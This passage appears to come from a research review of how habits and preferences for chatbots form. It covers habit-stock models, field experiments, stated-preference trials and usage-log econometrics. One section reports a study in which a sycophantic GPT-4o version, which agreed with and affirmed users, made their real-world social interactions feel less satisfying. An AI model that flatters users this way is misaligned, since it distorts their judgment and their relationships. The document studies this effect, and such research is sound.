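One period later, two things keep use down: what remains of the old shortfall in the stock, and the 19 minutes of lower use since then. The old shortfall must have been 19/k, because k times the shortfall gave 19 minutes. The new one is therefore ρ(19/k + 19), and multiplying by k gives a reduction in use of 19ρ(1 + k). The observed figure was 12 minutes, so

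ρ(1 + k) = 12/19 ≈ 0.63

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives ρ ≈ 0.29, and then k ≈ 1.16. These values are close to those in the example of the chatbot user with 17.5 conversations a week, but a period here lasts three weeks, so this habit fades more slowly.

Now suppose that temptation disappears for good and that use falls by one minute at once. In the next period, the smaller stock takes away another 0.34 minutes. Each further addition is 0.63 times the one before, so the total reduction approaches

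1 + 0.34/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 1.9 minutes

With this multiplier, an immediate effect of 22 minutes becomes about 42 minutes in the long run. Allcott and colleagues estimate 47.5 minutes, or 31% of all use of these apps. Most of the difference is because they start from the 24 minutes of the first three weeks with limits rather than the 12-week average of 22.

In their 2026 policy brief, Allcott and colleagues repeat the estimate of 31% and stress that the problem varies widely between people. Self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of daily use for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

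### How far to trust the long-run figure

The 47.5 minutes is a prediction for a period nobody observed, and one result of the experiment counts against it. If habit amplifies the effect of the limits, that effect should have grown as people's habit stocks ran down. The estimates imply growth from 24 minutes in the first three weeks to about 41 in the last three, but the measured effect shrank slightly, to 19 minutes in the final week. Allcott and colleagues note this discrepancy and suggest that people may have lost some of their motivation to use the limits, or that habit works differently when a tool reduces use than when a payment does. If the second explanation is right, we can't apply the multiplier from the bonus to the limits, and the long-run figure is too high. The evidence for the immediate effect of 22 to 24 minutes is stronger.

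The estimates are also imprecise. Even with 1,933 people in the analysis, the 95% confidence intervals run from 0.11 to 0.49 for ρ, from 0.6 to 3.3 for k, and from 34 to 75 minutes for the long-run effect. Halving the width of these intervals would take about four times as many participants.

Assumptions about temptation matter even more than sampling error. In their appendix, Allcott and colleagues repeat the calculation in several ways and get long-run effects between 43 and 127 minutes. The highest figures come from dropping the assumption that the limits remove all temptation. People with limits still said they wanted to use their phones less, which suggests some temptation remained.

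The main estimates also use the same k and ρ for everyone. Suppose instead that a third of participants had no habit and the rest had ρ = 0.12 and k = 4.1. If everyone responded equally to the bonus, the averages would again be 56, 19 and 12 minutes. The average multiplier would still be 1.9, but the multiplier would be 2.4 for people with the habit and 1 for everyone else. So the estimated average multiplier can be about right even if no participant has the estimated k and ρ.

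Allcott and colleagues list further reasons for caution. Their participants chose to join and were younger, more educated and more often female than American adults overall. Weighting the sample to better match the population increases the estimated effect of self-control problems. The experiment took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, and 88% of participants said the pandemic had increased their phone use, although the answers gave no clear sign that self-control had changed. The model assumes that demand changes linearly with price and that the habit stock decays by the same proportion in every period. The surveys also guided participants through setting their limits, so a feature buried in a settings menu would probably have had less effect.

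Participants knew they were in an experiment, and Allcott and colleagues say in the first version of their paper that they can't rule out that some behaved as they thought the researchers wanted. This matters most for the after-effect. Someone who has just been paid to use Instagram less, and whose phone is still recording every session, might hold back for a few more weeks out of embarrassment, which would look just like a habit in the data.

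The 2026 brief adds that short videos have become much more popular since 2020 and that the study covered only adults. Effects were similar among participants under 30, but the data can't show whether the same holds for people under 18.

### Adapting the experiment to chatbots

The use of chatbots for work is probably the biggest obstacle. Most people lose little by giving up an hour of Instagram, and participants gave up more than a third of their use for $2.50 an hour. A translator whose chatbot saves her an hour of paid work would ignore such an offer. A larger one might persuade her, but she might then put off her difficult texts until the paid weeks were over and use the chatbot more than usual to catch up. That extra use would hide any habit she had. And if most participants reduced only their idle chats, the estimates would apply mainly to idle chats rather than work.

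Time limits are harder to interpret too. Suppose a lawyer plans to use a chatbot for half an hour a day, but then a deadline is moved earlier and she needs two hours. If her limit stops her, the model attributes the blocked hour and a half to temptation, even though she needed it because of a deadline change she didn't know about when she made her plan. Researchers could reduce this problem by asking people to set limits only for personal use, provided they can tell it apart from work use.

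Workplace use also varies widely between people and changes over time. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a field experiment in which customer service agents at Alibaba could use replies suggested by an AI. About 18% of the agents never used them and 6% used them in every chat, so an average would describe few agents well. Use rose during the experiment, which is consistent with growing familiarity with the tool, according to the study. Paying people to use a new tool less would slow their learning, so the gap in use after the payments ended would reflect both weaker habit and less skill. It would be better to start the payments once use has levelled off.

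Researchers would have to decide what to pay for. Hours are a natural unit for social media, where people consume time on the app, but a chatbot user may send a single request and do something else while waiting for the answer. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) compared young adults who were dependent on AI chatbots with others who were not. The groups differed in how often they used chatbots and in how their use had changed over time, but not significantly in session length. A bonus for each day without a chatbot, or for each conversation below a person's usual number, might therefore target the relevant behaviour more closely than a bonus for each hour of reduced use.

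Measuring chatbot use would take more than a phone app. Phone Dashboard recorded only which app was open, so it would have counted a visit to ChatGPT's website as web browsing. Chatbots are also part of search engines, office software and programming tools, and many people use them on their employer's computer. Researchers would have to track use on all these devices or accept that participants could collect the bonus by switching to an untracked one.

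Switching providers raises a similar problem. *Measuring Substitution Patterns in the Attention Economy* (Aridor, 2025) found that people who lost access to Instagram or YouTube turned to many kinds of apps and, to a large extent, to activities away from screens. Someone who stops using ChatGPT for three weeks has closer substitutes, since Claude or Gemini can do most of the same tasks.

In the earlier example, with ρ = 0.3 and k = 1, suppose a payment leads someone to have ten fewer conversations with ChatGPT in one week, but five of them move to Gemini. If the habit is for chatbots in general, the stock falls only half as much as it would if none had moved, and the person has 1.5 fewer conversations the next week instead of 3 fewer. A researcher who sees only ChatGPT would divide 1.5 by 10 and conclude that kρ is 0.15, half its true value. The estimated long-run multiplier would be about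 1.4 instead of 1.75.

The error can also go the other way. If the same person comes to like Gemini and keeps using it, their ChatGPT use will stay low even though they want a chatbot as much as ever, and this lasting effect will look like a strong habit to the researcher. Something similar may have happened in Aridor's experiment on Instagram and YouTube, where people who lost access to YouTube spent more time on apps they had installed during the block.

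Substitution also affects the estimate of temptation. Participants with time limits reported using the same services about 4 minutes more a day on other devices. When Allcott and colleagues allow for this, the estimated long-run effect of self-control problems rises from 47.5 to 57.4 minutes, because a limit that people can partly evade removes only part of their overuse. If half of the blocked chatbot use moved to an equally tempting competitor, the same correction would double the estimate.

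Asking participants about their other chatbots would help only a little. *Tailored to you* asked people how often they used AI outside the study, and its main results held after adjusting for their answers. It adjusted using each person's earliest answer, which is reasonable if the study itself does not change outside use. But a payment to avoid one chatbot would directly change how much people use others. The bonus would therefore have to cover all chatbots together, with software that records use of all of them.

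People use Instagram partly because their friends do, so one person cutting back can affect how much others use it. The model of Allcott and colleagues leaves this out, which matters less for a chatbot that people use alone. Product updates are also less of a problem than they are when analysing usage records. If a better version of the chatbot comes out during the experiment, both groups get it at once, so the difference between them still shows the effect of the payment, unless the new version also changes how strongly past use matters.

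Researchers could try to increase use as well as reduce it, for instance by paying people to talk to a companion chatbot every day. The effect on later use might be small. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), only 22% of the people whose daily task was to chat with a companion carried on after the 21 days, compared with 62% of those whose task was to play word games.

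## The case for measuring preferences directly

Chatbot use can rise without any change in preferences. If a hospital required its nurses to draft every handover note with a chatbot, their use would rise from nothing to dozens of conversations a week, even if they disliked the chatbot as much as on the first day. The hospital's logs would look much as they would if the nurses were forming a habit. Preferences can also change while use stays the same. A woman with only twenty free minutes each evening may come to want an hour with the chatbot, or to prefer it to phoning her brother, while her recorded use stays at twenty minutes.

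For this reason, some researchers prefer to measure preferences directly. Part of their argument is theoretical and would hold even if providers released complete records. The rest depends on experiments from 2025 and 2026.

### Fixed tastes and a changing stock

Stigler and Becker argued in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977) that economists should explain behaviour as if tastes never changed and were much the same for everyone. They would say that someone who enjoys music more the more they have heard has become better at appreciating it, so that an hour of listening now yields more of something they valued all along. Most people would call this an acquired taste. Becker and Murphy's model follows Stigler and Becker's approach, keeping tastes fixed while the habit stock changes.

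Suppose a man values an evening call with a friend at 7 and an evening with a chatbot at 4 + 0.5s, where s is his habit stock. In January s is 2, so he values the chatbot at 5 and phones the friend. By June s has grown to 10, so he values the chatbot at 9 and opens it instead. His ranking has reversed, but the formula 4 + 0.5s has not changed. Economists could call this a new preference or an old preference with a larger stock. His behaviour can't show which description is right, because both predict the same choices.

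For the question of what people later want, it works well enough to define a changed preference as a changed ranking of the options in front of a person, with circumstances and beliefs about those options held fixed. Rain can reverse someone's ranking of a picnic and a film without changing their tastes, so circumstances have to stay the same. The definition should also exclude someone who discovers that the chatbot gives better advice than he expected, because he still wants good advice and has only changed his mind about where to find it. The man with the growing habit stock has changed his preferences in this sense, and for this question any further dispute about what economists should call the change is only about words.

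The reply works less well for questions of welfare. With a fixed utility function, January and June can be compared, and the man seems to have gained, since his evenings are now worth 9 instead of 7. If his standards have changed as well, the two numbers are not comparable. Even with fixed standards, his choices don't reveal φ, the direct effect of the stock on well-being. If each unit of the stock lowers his well-being by half a unit through poorer sleep, January is worth 6 and June only 4, but researchers would have to ask him how he sleeps to learn this.

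### The same demand from different motives

*A Model of Addiction and Social Interactions* (Reif, 2018) shows formally that different preferences can lead to the same demand. Reif adds the influence of other people to a habit model and compares two forms of it. With "conformity", people dislike using a product more or less than those around them. With "spillovers", the product is worth more to each person when others use it too. An office worker, for example, might use a chatbot to keep pace with her colleagues, or because the tips they share make it more useful to her.

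Let m be her colleagues' average use and g the strength of their influence. Conformity adds −(g/2)(x − m)² to her utility, and spillovers add g·x·m. If she ignores the future, her best level of use is

conformity: x = (c + ζs + gm − p)/(g − η)

spillovers: x = (c + ζs + gm − p)/(−η)

where c collects everything else that makes the chatbot appealing. Now let ζ = 1 and g = 0.5 in both cases, with η = −1.5 under conformity and η = −2 under spillovers. Both denominators equal 2, so both equations become

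x = 0.5(c + s + 0.5m − p)

Even a perfect estimate of this equation would not show which motive is at work, and the motives have different consequences for welfare. Suppose everyone has 17.5 conversations a week. Under spillovers, a small increase in colleagues' use benefits each person at a rate of 0.5 × 17.5 = 8.75 per conversation, so there is a case for subsidising use. Under conformity, the net benefit is zero, so there is no such case.

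Reif also proposes a way to distinguish the motives using only data on behaviour. If the motive is conformity, people in groups with stronger social influence should respond less to price and to their own habit stock. If it is spillovers, they should differ only in responding more strongly to other people's use. The method assumes that the groups are otherwise alike in their preferences, which may be reasonable for some goods. With that assumption, researchers who rely on demand data can get around the equivalence, which also matters less for chatbots that people use alone. Even so, a good model of use can leave open who gains from it and by how much.

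### Liking and wanting over four weeks

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) set out to measure how much people enjoy a chatbot separately from how much they want to keep talking to it. Addiction researchers distinguish "liking" from "wanting" because people sometimes keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

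Kirk and colleagues adjusted the internal activations of Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, to produce five versions, from cold and formal (−1) through the unaltered model (0) to very warm (+1). Replies from the warmer, "relationship-seeking" versions included jokes, talk about the chatbot itself, and expressions of feeling and of interest in the user. Kirk and colleagues also randomised whether people discussed emotional matters or British policy debates, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, giving 20 combinations.

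Of the 2,028 British adults who signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 stayed to the end. They talked to their chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

After each conversation, participants rated how engaging and how likeable the chatbot was from 0 to 100, which together measured "liking". To measure "wanting", they rated once a week how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished. Participants at first found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but this difference fell to 4 points by the twentieth session. Sadness rose by about 2 points a week throughout the trial, and somewhat faster with the warmer versions.

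Kirk and colleagues then estimated each person's trends in liking and wanting, and sorted people by the direction of the two trends.

| Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | 45.2% |
| Falling | Rising | 23.0% |
| Falling | Falling | 18.1% |
| Rising | Falling | 13.8% |

They interpret falling liking with rising wanting as a sign that dependency is forming. The 23% of participants who showed both trends is weak evidence for this on its own. Liking fell for 41% of participants and wanting rose for 68%, so if the two trends were unrelated, 28% would show both, which is more than the observed share. The 23% also includes people whose liking fell only slightly, and much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose their chatbot.

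The comparisons between randomised groups are more informative. The odds that liking fell while wanting rose were 1.28 times as high with relationship-seeking chatbots as with colder ones, and 1.27 times as high with emotional topics as with political ones. For people who had both a relationship-seeking chatbot and emotional topics, the odds were 1.70 times those of people who had neither. The ratio of 1.28 corresponds to a rise from roughly 21% to 25% of people, or one more person in every 23. The ratio of 1.70 corresponds to a rise from about 18% to 27%, or one more in every 11. The p-values were 0.025, 0.015 and 0.002, but the tests were one-sided, so they could detect only an increase. Two-sided tests would roughly double these values, which would put the result for relationship-seeking at the usual threshold of 0.05.

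Usage records could not have revealed any of these differences, because everyone had the same schedule of conversations. They also could not have shown that the warmer versions made no detectable difference to people's emotional or social health over the month. But because the schedule was fixed, nobody knows whether the sadder participants would have chosen to use the chatbot more. The closest evidence comes from asking people how likely they were to seek AI companionship in future. Their answers were 5.8 points higher after four weeks with relationship-seeking versions than with colder ones, and 7.5 points higher after emotional conversations than after political ones. Among people who had only a single session, neither difference was significant a month later.

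### A person or a chatbot

Wanting more conversations with a chatbot is different from preferring it to a person. Evidence on whether people prefer chatbots to people comes largely from the 28-day trial with 981 participants that accompanied OpenAI's analysis of its usage records. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice. They also assigned each person personal topics (such as what they were most grateful for), non-personal topics (such as how historical events shaped modern technology) or a free choice of topic.

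The four main outcomes were loneliness, socialising with people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. In the analysis that accounts for each person answering several weekly surveys, neither the type of chatbot nor the topic had a significant effect on any of the four. The March 2025 version of the paper also contains simpler regressions with several significant differences, such as lower emotional dependence after personal conversations than after freely chosen ones. These regressions deserve less trust because they have 4,896 degrees of freedom for 981 people. This suggests that they treat each person's five rows of data as coming from five different people, which would make the standard errors too small. Participants who spent more time with the chatbot did worse on all four outcomes, but they chose how much time to spend, so other differences between people could explain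 the pattern.

None of the four outcomes measures whom a person would rather talk to. Participants also reported whom they would rather talk to about personal issues, both at the start and at the end. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, a policy article by Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), reports how their answers changed.

| Assigned topic | Preference for a human | Preference for AI |
|---|---|---|
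| Personal | Down 10.3% | Up 11.6% |
| Free choice | Down 5.4% | Up 9.5% |
| Non-personal | Little change | Little change |

The article does not specify whether these figures are percentages or percentage points. If 60% of a group initially preferred a human, a fall of 10.3 percentage points would leave 49.7%, while a fall of 10.3% would leave 53.8%.

The two columns don't match, so the figures can't be percentage-point changes in a choice between only "human" and "AI", where every point that humans lost would go to AI. If they are relative percentage changes in those two answers, 53% of the personal group and 64% of the free-choice group must have preferred a human at the start, and randomly formed groups of this size would rarely differ by that much. Most likely, participants had a third answer available or rated humans and AI separately. The size of the change remains uncertain.

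The article also reports no test of whether the groups differed. A clear change in one group and a negligible change in another don't prove a difference, because both estimates have some error. Each topic group had about 327 people. If the figures are percentage points and three in ten people changed their answer, the difference between two groups would have a standard error of about 4 points. On these assumptions, the difference between personal and non-personal topics is probably real, but the effects of personal topics (11.6) and freely chosen topics (9.5) on the preference for AI are too close to tell apart.

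The trial had no group without a chatbot. Holidays or news about AI could have shifted everyone's answers, but they would also have affected the non-personal group, whose answers hardly moved. The trial is therefore evidence about how the topic of conversation affects this preference, and it offers little sign that five minutes of daily use changes it regardless of topic. Dropout is another concern, since only 981 of the 2,539 people enrolled remained in the final sample. If people who disliked confiding in a chatbot were more likely to leave the personal group, the shift would look larger than it was.

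In a later paper, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) did compare AI with people in two short experiments. The 944 participants in the analysis recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather share it with a chatbot or with another participant. They then had a five-minute text conversation with one or the other, chosen at random regardless of their answer. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI chose AI for a future conversation, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

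Shi and colleagues conclude that talking to an AI makes people more willing to choose it again. Their own figures suggest that most of the difference between the groups came from people who talked to a human stranger and became less willing to choose AI. Judging by the group sizes implied by their statistical tests, about 68% of the AI group and 62% of the human group had chosen AI beforehand. So the preference for AI rose by about 2 percentage points in the AI group and fell by about 17 in the human group. This comparison is rough because the questions before and after were not quite the same, and a third group with no conversation would have made it more reliable. Participants also revised their beliefs about their partners, which could explain the results instead of habit.

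### Flattery and satisfaction with people

A chatbot could also change how people feel about their friends and family without changing how often they see them. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,364 American adults over three weeks in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Participants in three groups each had twelve conversations about personal matters with one of three versions of GPT-4o. The sycophantic version agreed with users and affirmed their views, the second stayed neutral, and the third challenged them. A fourth group used no chatbot for the study and completed only the first and last surveys.

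People who used the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 on a 7-point scale, compared with 5.70 for people who used the neutral version, a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Ibrahim and colleagues planned this measure in advance but as exploratory, so the result needs replication. Because the study compared two chatbots, the difference shows an effect of flattery, not of chatbot use in general. Both groups reported spending the same amount of time with other people, so a researcher who measured only time with friends or with the chatbot would have missed the effect.

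The trial also measured how inclined people were to seek advice from the AI and from those close to them. People still leaned towards friends and family, but by 0.37 points less in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. This difference may not reflect a change in preference, because the two groups were rating different chatbots. People may prefer a flattering chatbot to a neutral one from the first conversation, which is consistent with the difference appearing early and persisting across the three weeks. The result on satisfaction is better evidence that people changed, because both groups were rating the same kind of thing, their dealings with other people.

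In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether a chatbot that always takes the user's side turns people against those they have quarrelled with. They found no increase in blame after a single conversation. They think friends seem less satisfying when a chatbot makes people feel almost as well understood. Their statistical analysis is consistent with this explanation, but they did not vary the feeling of being understood independently of the flattery.

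### Do the answers predict choices?

Critics doubt that stated preferences predict behaviour, because respondents face no consequences for their answers. Shi and colleagues concede that self-reported preferences may not match what people do. People's accounts of their own chatbot use also sometimes differ from the logs. In the five-minute experiments, participants had little reason to answer carefully, since chance decided which partner they got. Shi and colleagues suggest that some may have asked for the opposite of what they wanted, hoping to get their real choice.

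One remedy is to observe a choice that requires people to give something up. At the end of their trial, Kirk and colleagues told participants that the servers would shut down and let them say goodbye to the chatbot. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took unpaid time. 44% chose to do it, and their average sadness score was 66, compared with 36 for everyone else. The sadness ratings therefore predict behaviour to some extent. But people with relationship-seeking versions were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than people with colder ones, although they had reported more sadness. The two measures therefore give similar results for which people were attached, but different results for whether warmth caused the attachment.

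Researchers could go further by carrying out some of the choices, as Allcott and colleagues did. In a chatbot study, people could choose between half an hour with a trained listener and half an hour with a chatbot plus some money, and one in ten could receive what they chose. Suppose someone needs $3 to accept the chatbot in March but only $1 in April. Her preference has moved $2 towards the chatbot, which researchers could compare directly with the dollar values in a habit model.

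Participants may also guess what the researchers expect and answer accordingly. Random assignment removes this problem only if all groups are equally likely to guess, and in the 28-day trial they probably were not. Some participants discussed personal issues with an AI for a month and were asked, on the first day and again at the end, whether they would rather discuss such issues with a human or an AI. They could easily work out the purpose of the question. People who spent the month on recipes and remote work had fewer clues.

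Trials that vary only the chatbot's manner are less vulnerable to participants trying to please the researchers. Ibrahim and colleagues did not tell participants which version they had, and the groups with chatbots chose from the same list of topics. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, attachment was highest with the moderately warm version (+0.5) and lower with the warmest (+1). Participants trying to please the researchers would more likely have reported the most attachment to the warmest version.

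A question's wording can affect answers as much as any treatment. In the five-minute experiments, about two thirds of participants initially preferred AI, whereas at the start of the 28-day trial more people preferred a human. Shi and colleagues suggest that this is because "human" meant a stranger in the short experiments but could include a close friend or a therapist in the long trial. Asking the same question twice doesn't fully solve this problem, because after a month of daily prompts people may take "personal issues" to mean smaller worries, which they may always have been happy to discuss with a chatbot. Researchers could reduce such shifts by naming both the person and the problem, for instance by asking whether someone would discuss a quarrel at work with their sister or with ChatGPT.

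## Do chatbot logs show effects of past use or lasting differences between users?

People who used a chatbot last week are more likely to use it this week than people who didn't. Around 1980 the economist James Heckman studied the same pattern in employment, where people who work one year are more likely to work the next. He distinguished state dependence, in which working changes a person's later chances of working, from heterogeneity, in which some people are more likely to work in every year and a past job is only a sign of that difference.

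Suppose a chatbot has equal numbers of two kinds of users. Regulars use it in 80% of weeks and occasional users in 20%, and using it one week doesn't affect whether they use it the next. Of the people active in a given week, 80% are regulars, so 68% of the group is active the week after (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Of the people who were idle, only 20% are regulars, so 32% are active the week after. The gap of 36 percentage points, which an analyst may mistake for habit, comes entirely from lasting differences between users.

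The mistake leads to wrong predictions. If the gap were an effect of past use, persuading 100 active users to skip a week would result in 36 fewer active users the week after. In the example, it would not change the number of active users that week.

### The order of active weeks

One clue is whether the gap shrinks as the analyst looks further back. In the example, it is 36 points at both one week and ten weeks, because regular users remain regular users. If all users were instead alike, and an active week raised the chance of activity in the next from 32% to 68%, the gap would be 36 points after one week, 13 after two and 5 after three. Real logs probably contain both patterns, so the gap falls at first and then levels off above zero. The gap that remains suggests lasting differences, while the part that fades could come from habit, exam periods or three-week projects.

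The order of active and idle weeks in each person's record also helps distinguish state dependence from lasting differences between users. Among users who were active in week 1, idle in week 4, and active in exactly one of the two weeks between, the only possible records are active-active-idle-idle and active-idle-active-idle. Without state dependence, each user is equally likely to produce either record. For example, a regular with a 0.8 chance of being active each week has a 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 chance of producing each one. A habit that fades makes the first record more common because it groups active weeks together.

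Gary Chamberlain, and later Bo Honoré and Ekaterini Kyriazidou, built estimators on this idea. Economists call them semiparametric because they require no assumption about how rates of use vary between people. They use only a small part of the data. In the example, about 10% of users have one of these two records or a mirror image of one, but a provider with millions of users would still have enough data. The estimators also require that nothing except habit makes neighbouring weeks alike, which is harder to satisfy.

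Neither clue can separate the effects of past use from lasting differences between users if the habit never fades. For example, users could start out identical, each with a 50% chance of using the chatbot in week 1. In each later week, the chance is (active weeks so far + 1) / (total weeks so far + 2). Someone active in week 1 then has a two-thirds chance of being active in week 2, while someone idle has a one-third chance. Random differences in early use persist, so some people end up using the chatbot nearly every week and others almost never.

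Suppose everyone in one population starts with a 50% chance of using a chatbot in a given week, and each active week raises that chance while each inactive week lowers it, according to a model called Pólya's urn. In a second population, people form no habit, and their lasting rates of use are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The two populations produce every possible sequence of active and inactive weeks with the same frequency. In both, for example, a third of people are active in each of the first two weeks. Researchers therefore couldn't distinguish the populations from usage logs alone, however long the logs were or however many people they covered. They could do so by blocking the chatbot for the first month, which would permanently lower later use in the first population and have no effect in the second.

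The habit stock in the earlier sections does decay, so researchers can in principle detect it in logs, but the more slowly it decays, the more it resembles a lasting trait.

### Regression methods and their limits

The most common remedy is to use fixed effects. The analyst subtracts each user's average from that user's weekly figures, then checks whether above-average weeks tend to follow above-average weeks. This removes every lasting difference between users, including unmeasured ones.

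In short records, however, it introduces a bias of its own. A user's weekly deviations from their average must add up to zero, so if one week is above average, the others are more likely to be below it. Stephen Nickell derived a formula for the size of this bias in 1981. The table applies it to the effect of one extra conversation last week on the number of conversations this week, for people who ignore the future.

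| Weeks of records per user | Estimate if the true effect is 0 | Estimate if the true effect is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.25 | 0.02 |
| 13 | −0.08 | 0.28 |
| 53 | −0.02 | 0.37 |

With five weeks of records, fixed effects estimate a substantial habit as close to zero. Adding more weeks reduces this error, but adding more users does not. But fixed effects also assume that each user's baseline stays the same, which is less likely over a year of logs. People change jobs, finish degrees and have children, and any slow shift in how much they need a chatbot will look like habit.

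Analysts can instead work with changes from one week to the next, which also removes the baseline. They then use each person's level of use from two or more weeks earlier as an instrument for last week's change. Manuel Arellano and Stephen Bond popularized this approach in 1991. It avoids Nickell's bias, but only if a shock in one week doesn't carry over into the next. A project that raises someone's use for several weeks breaks this condition, and persistent shocks cause a similar problem in aggregate sales data.

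Random-effects methods assume that users' baselines follow some distribution, usually a bell curve, and estimate its width rather than each user's baseline. They can work with short records, but they run into what Heckman called the initial-conditions problem, which is that use in the first recorded week already depends on the user's baseline. In the example, regulars make up 80% of the people who were active that week and 20% of those who were idle. A model that takes the first week as given and assumes that both groups have the same mix of baselines can only attribute their later difference to habit.

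Heckman proposed modeling first-week use with a separate equation. Jeffrey Wooldridge later suggested letting the distribution of users' baselines depend on first-week use. Both methods require an assumption about how baselines and first-week use are related. Records that begin on the day someone opens an account help, and a provider can have these. But a new ChatGPT user may already have a habit formed with Claude.

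Instruments such as outages and randomised payments avoid these difficulties, because they change past use for reasons unrelated to a person's baseline.

### Copilot users over six months

No published log study appears to have estimated how use in one week affects use in the next. Existing studies give good evidence of lasting differences between users, but much less about habit.

Some of these differences determine who starts using a chatbot. Yan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant*, analysed 31 million users of the Chinese travel platform Ctrip, 6.1% of whom had tried its AI assistant. Those who had tried it spent an average of 797 minutes logged in to the platform, compared with 355 minutes for everyone else. Yan and colleagues warn against concluding that the assistant caused this gap, since people who are on the platform more often also see the assistant's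 icon more often.

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) provide the most detailed comparison of differences between users with changes within individual users. They took Microsoft Bing Copilot conversations from January to September 2024 and dropped everyone who appeared in the first three months, so that most of the remaining users would be new. They then sampled about 250 people for each number of active days from 1 up to 50 or more, which gave them 11,905 users and about 813,000 conversations.

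Hicke and Tomlinson divided each person's active days into quarters and compared the first with the last. Sentence length, a rough measure of how complex requests were, grew by 6 to 10%. The share of conversations with a completed task rose by 0 to 2%. Over the same six months, changes in the user population as a whole were about three times as large as these individual changes, and differences between more and less active users were about ten times as large. The most active group, with 26 or more active days, wrote more complex messages and did more professional work from early on.

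Overall use changed more than individual users' behavior did, because new people kept arriving. Simple factual questions fell from 62% of conversations in the first ten days to 49% in the last ten. Hicke and Tomlinson grouped people by start date and found that later arrivals already behaved differently when they started. A provider that looked only at averages could easily mistake the arrival of new users for a change in existing ones.

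They conclude that users' habits are "sticky", which is fair in the everyday sense that people kept doing what they did at the start. This doesn't show that early use caused later use, because a lasting trait would produce the same stability.

The study can't rule out a habit either, because of how it measures time. Hicke and Tomlinson number each person's active days and leave out the idle days between them. Someone who goes from one active day a week to seven, with the same kinds of conversation on each, would appear unchanged, even though a habit model is meant to explain that increase. The study measures quantity only by conversations per active day and messages per conversation. Messages per conversation fell over time among people with 11 to 25 active days but rose in the population.

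Another problem is that Hicke and Tomlinson grouped users by their activity over the whole period. If some people form a habit in the first few days, they will end up in the most active group and will already look different in their first quarter. For someone with 40 active days, that quarter covers ten days, which may be long enough for a habit to form. The early differences therefore favour lasting traits but don't prove that the traits came before any use. Hicke and Tomlinson also point out that their averages could hide individual changes in opposite directions.

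In OpenAI's analysis for *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, researchers followed people from the day they first ranked among the 1,000 heaviest users of Advanced Voice Mode. For each person with at least 14 days of use, they fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations that contained a given emotional cue, such as a pet name. Most lines were flat or sloped downwards, but the share clearly rose for a small group of people.

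People joined the list on a day of exceptionally heavy use, so many were probably at a personal peak, and some decline was likely even if nothing about them had changed. The rising group is more interesting, but the researchers had too little information to tell whether the chatbot or events in these people's lives caused the rise. The lines track what people talked about, so they don't show whether anyone's use of ChatGPT increased.

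### Early wording in WildChat

WildChat is a public collection of chats that people shared in return for free access to OpenAI's models. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) followed 7,955 of these people through about 140,000 sessions between April 2023 and May 2024. They split each opening message into the task and the wording around it, such as "can you help me", and measured how much that wording varied between a person's sessions.

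The wording settled quickly. By their twentieth session, long-term users had brought about 14 kinds of task on average but had used only three or four kinds of wording. When Zhu and colleagues shuffled each person's sessions into random order, the trend towards more similar wording disappeared. Shuffling leaves a person's lasting traits intact, so this is the best evidence in these studies that people themselves changed. Each person settled into their own pattern rather than converging on the same wording as others.

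The next claim is that early choices shape later ones. Zhu and colleagues picked 13 words and phrases and checked whether people had used each one in their first five sessions. Depending on the word or phrase, those who had were 5.7 to 49.4 times as likely to use it in a later session as those who had not. For "please", the rates were 29% for early users and 2.5% for the others.

Lasting differences between users could produce numbers like these on their own. Suppose 8% of people always write "please" in 60% of their opening messages, and everyone else always writes it in 2%. Then 17% of people would use the word at least once in their first five sessions, which matches the data. Those people would use it in 29% of later sessions, compared with 2.1% for people who didn't use it in their first five.

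Zhu and colleagues anticipated this objection. They fitted a random-effects model in which each person has a baseline tendency to use a given word, and early use of "please" still multiplied the odds of later use by 79. But the model assumes that baselines have the same distribution among people who used the word early and people who did not. If some people are more polite than others, this assumption is false, and the estimated effect of word use in the first five sessions will include the effect of their politeness. More data on the same people would not solve this initial-conditions problem, because whether someone used a word early is fixed for each person, as their baseline is.

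They also tested two arbitrary features, the letter "b" and the comma, which were only a little over twice as likely to recur. They take the difference as a sign that meaningful phrases have a special effect. However, 9.5% of later messages from people who had not used a comma early contained one, so the ratio for commas could not have exceeded about 10.5. They say elsewhere in the paper that their data can't support causal conclusions.

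Zhu and colleagues found 246 people who had used GPT-3.5 and then tried GPT-4. The wording of their first GPT-4 sessions differed more from their last GPT-3.5 sessions than those last sessions differed from one another. This could mean that changing products disrupts a habit. But people chose when to switch, and may have switched because they had a new kind of task. A comparison with people who stayed on GPT-3.5 over the same weeks would have helped.

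Only one of the results concerns how long people kept using the service. People whose wording varied more in their first four sessions stayed longer, and each additional 0.01 of variety went with 5.6% more remaining days of use. For comparison, one person's wording typically differed by about 0.1 between neighbouring sessions, on a scale where 0 means identical. One would expect the opposite result if settled wording were a sign of strong attachment to the chatbot. Perhaps people with more varied needs both experiment more and have more reasons to return.

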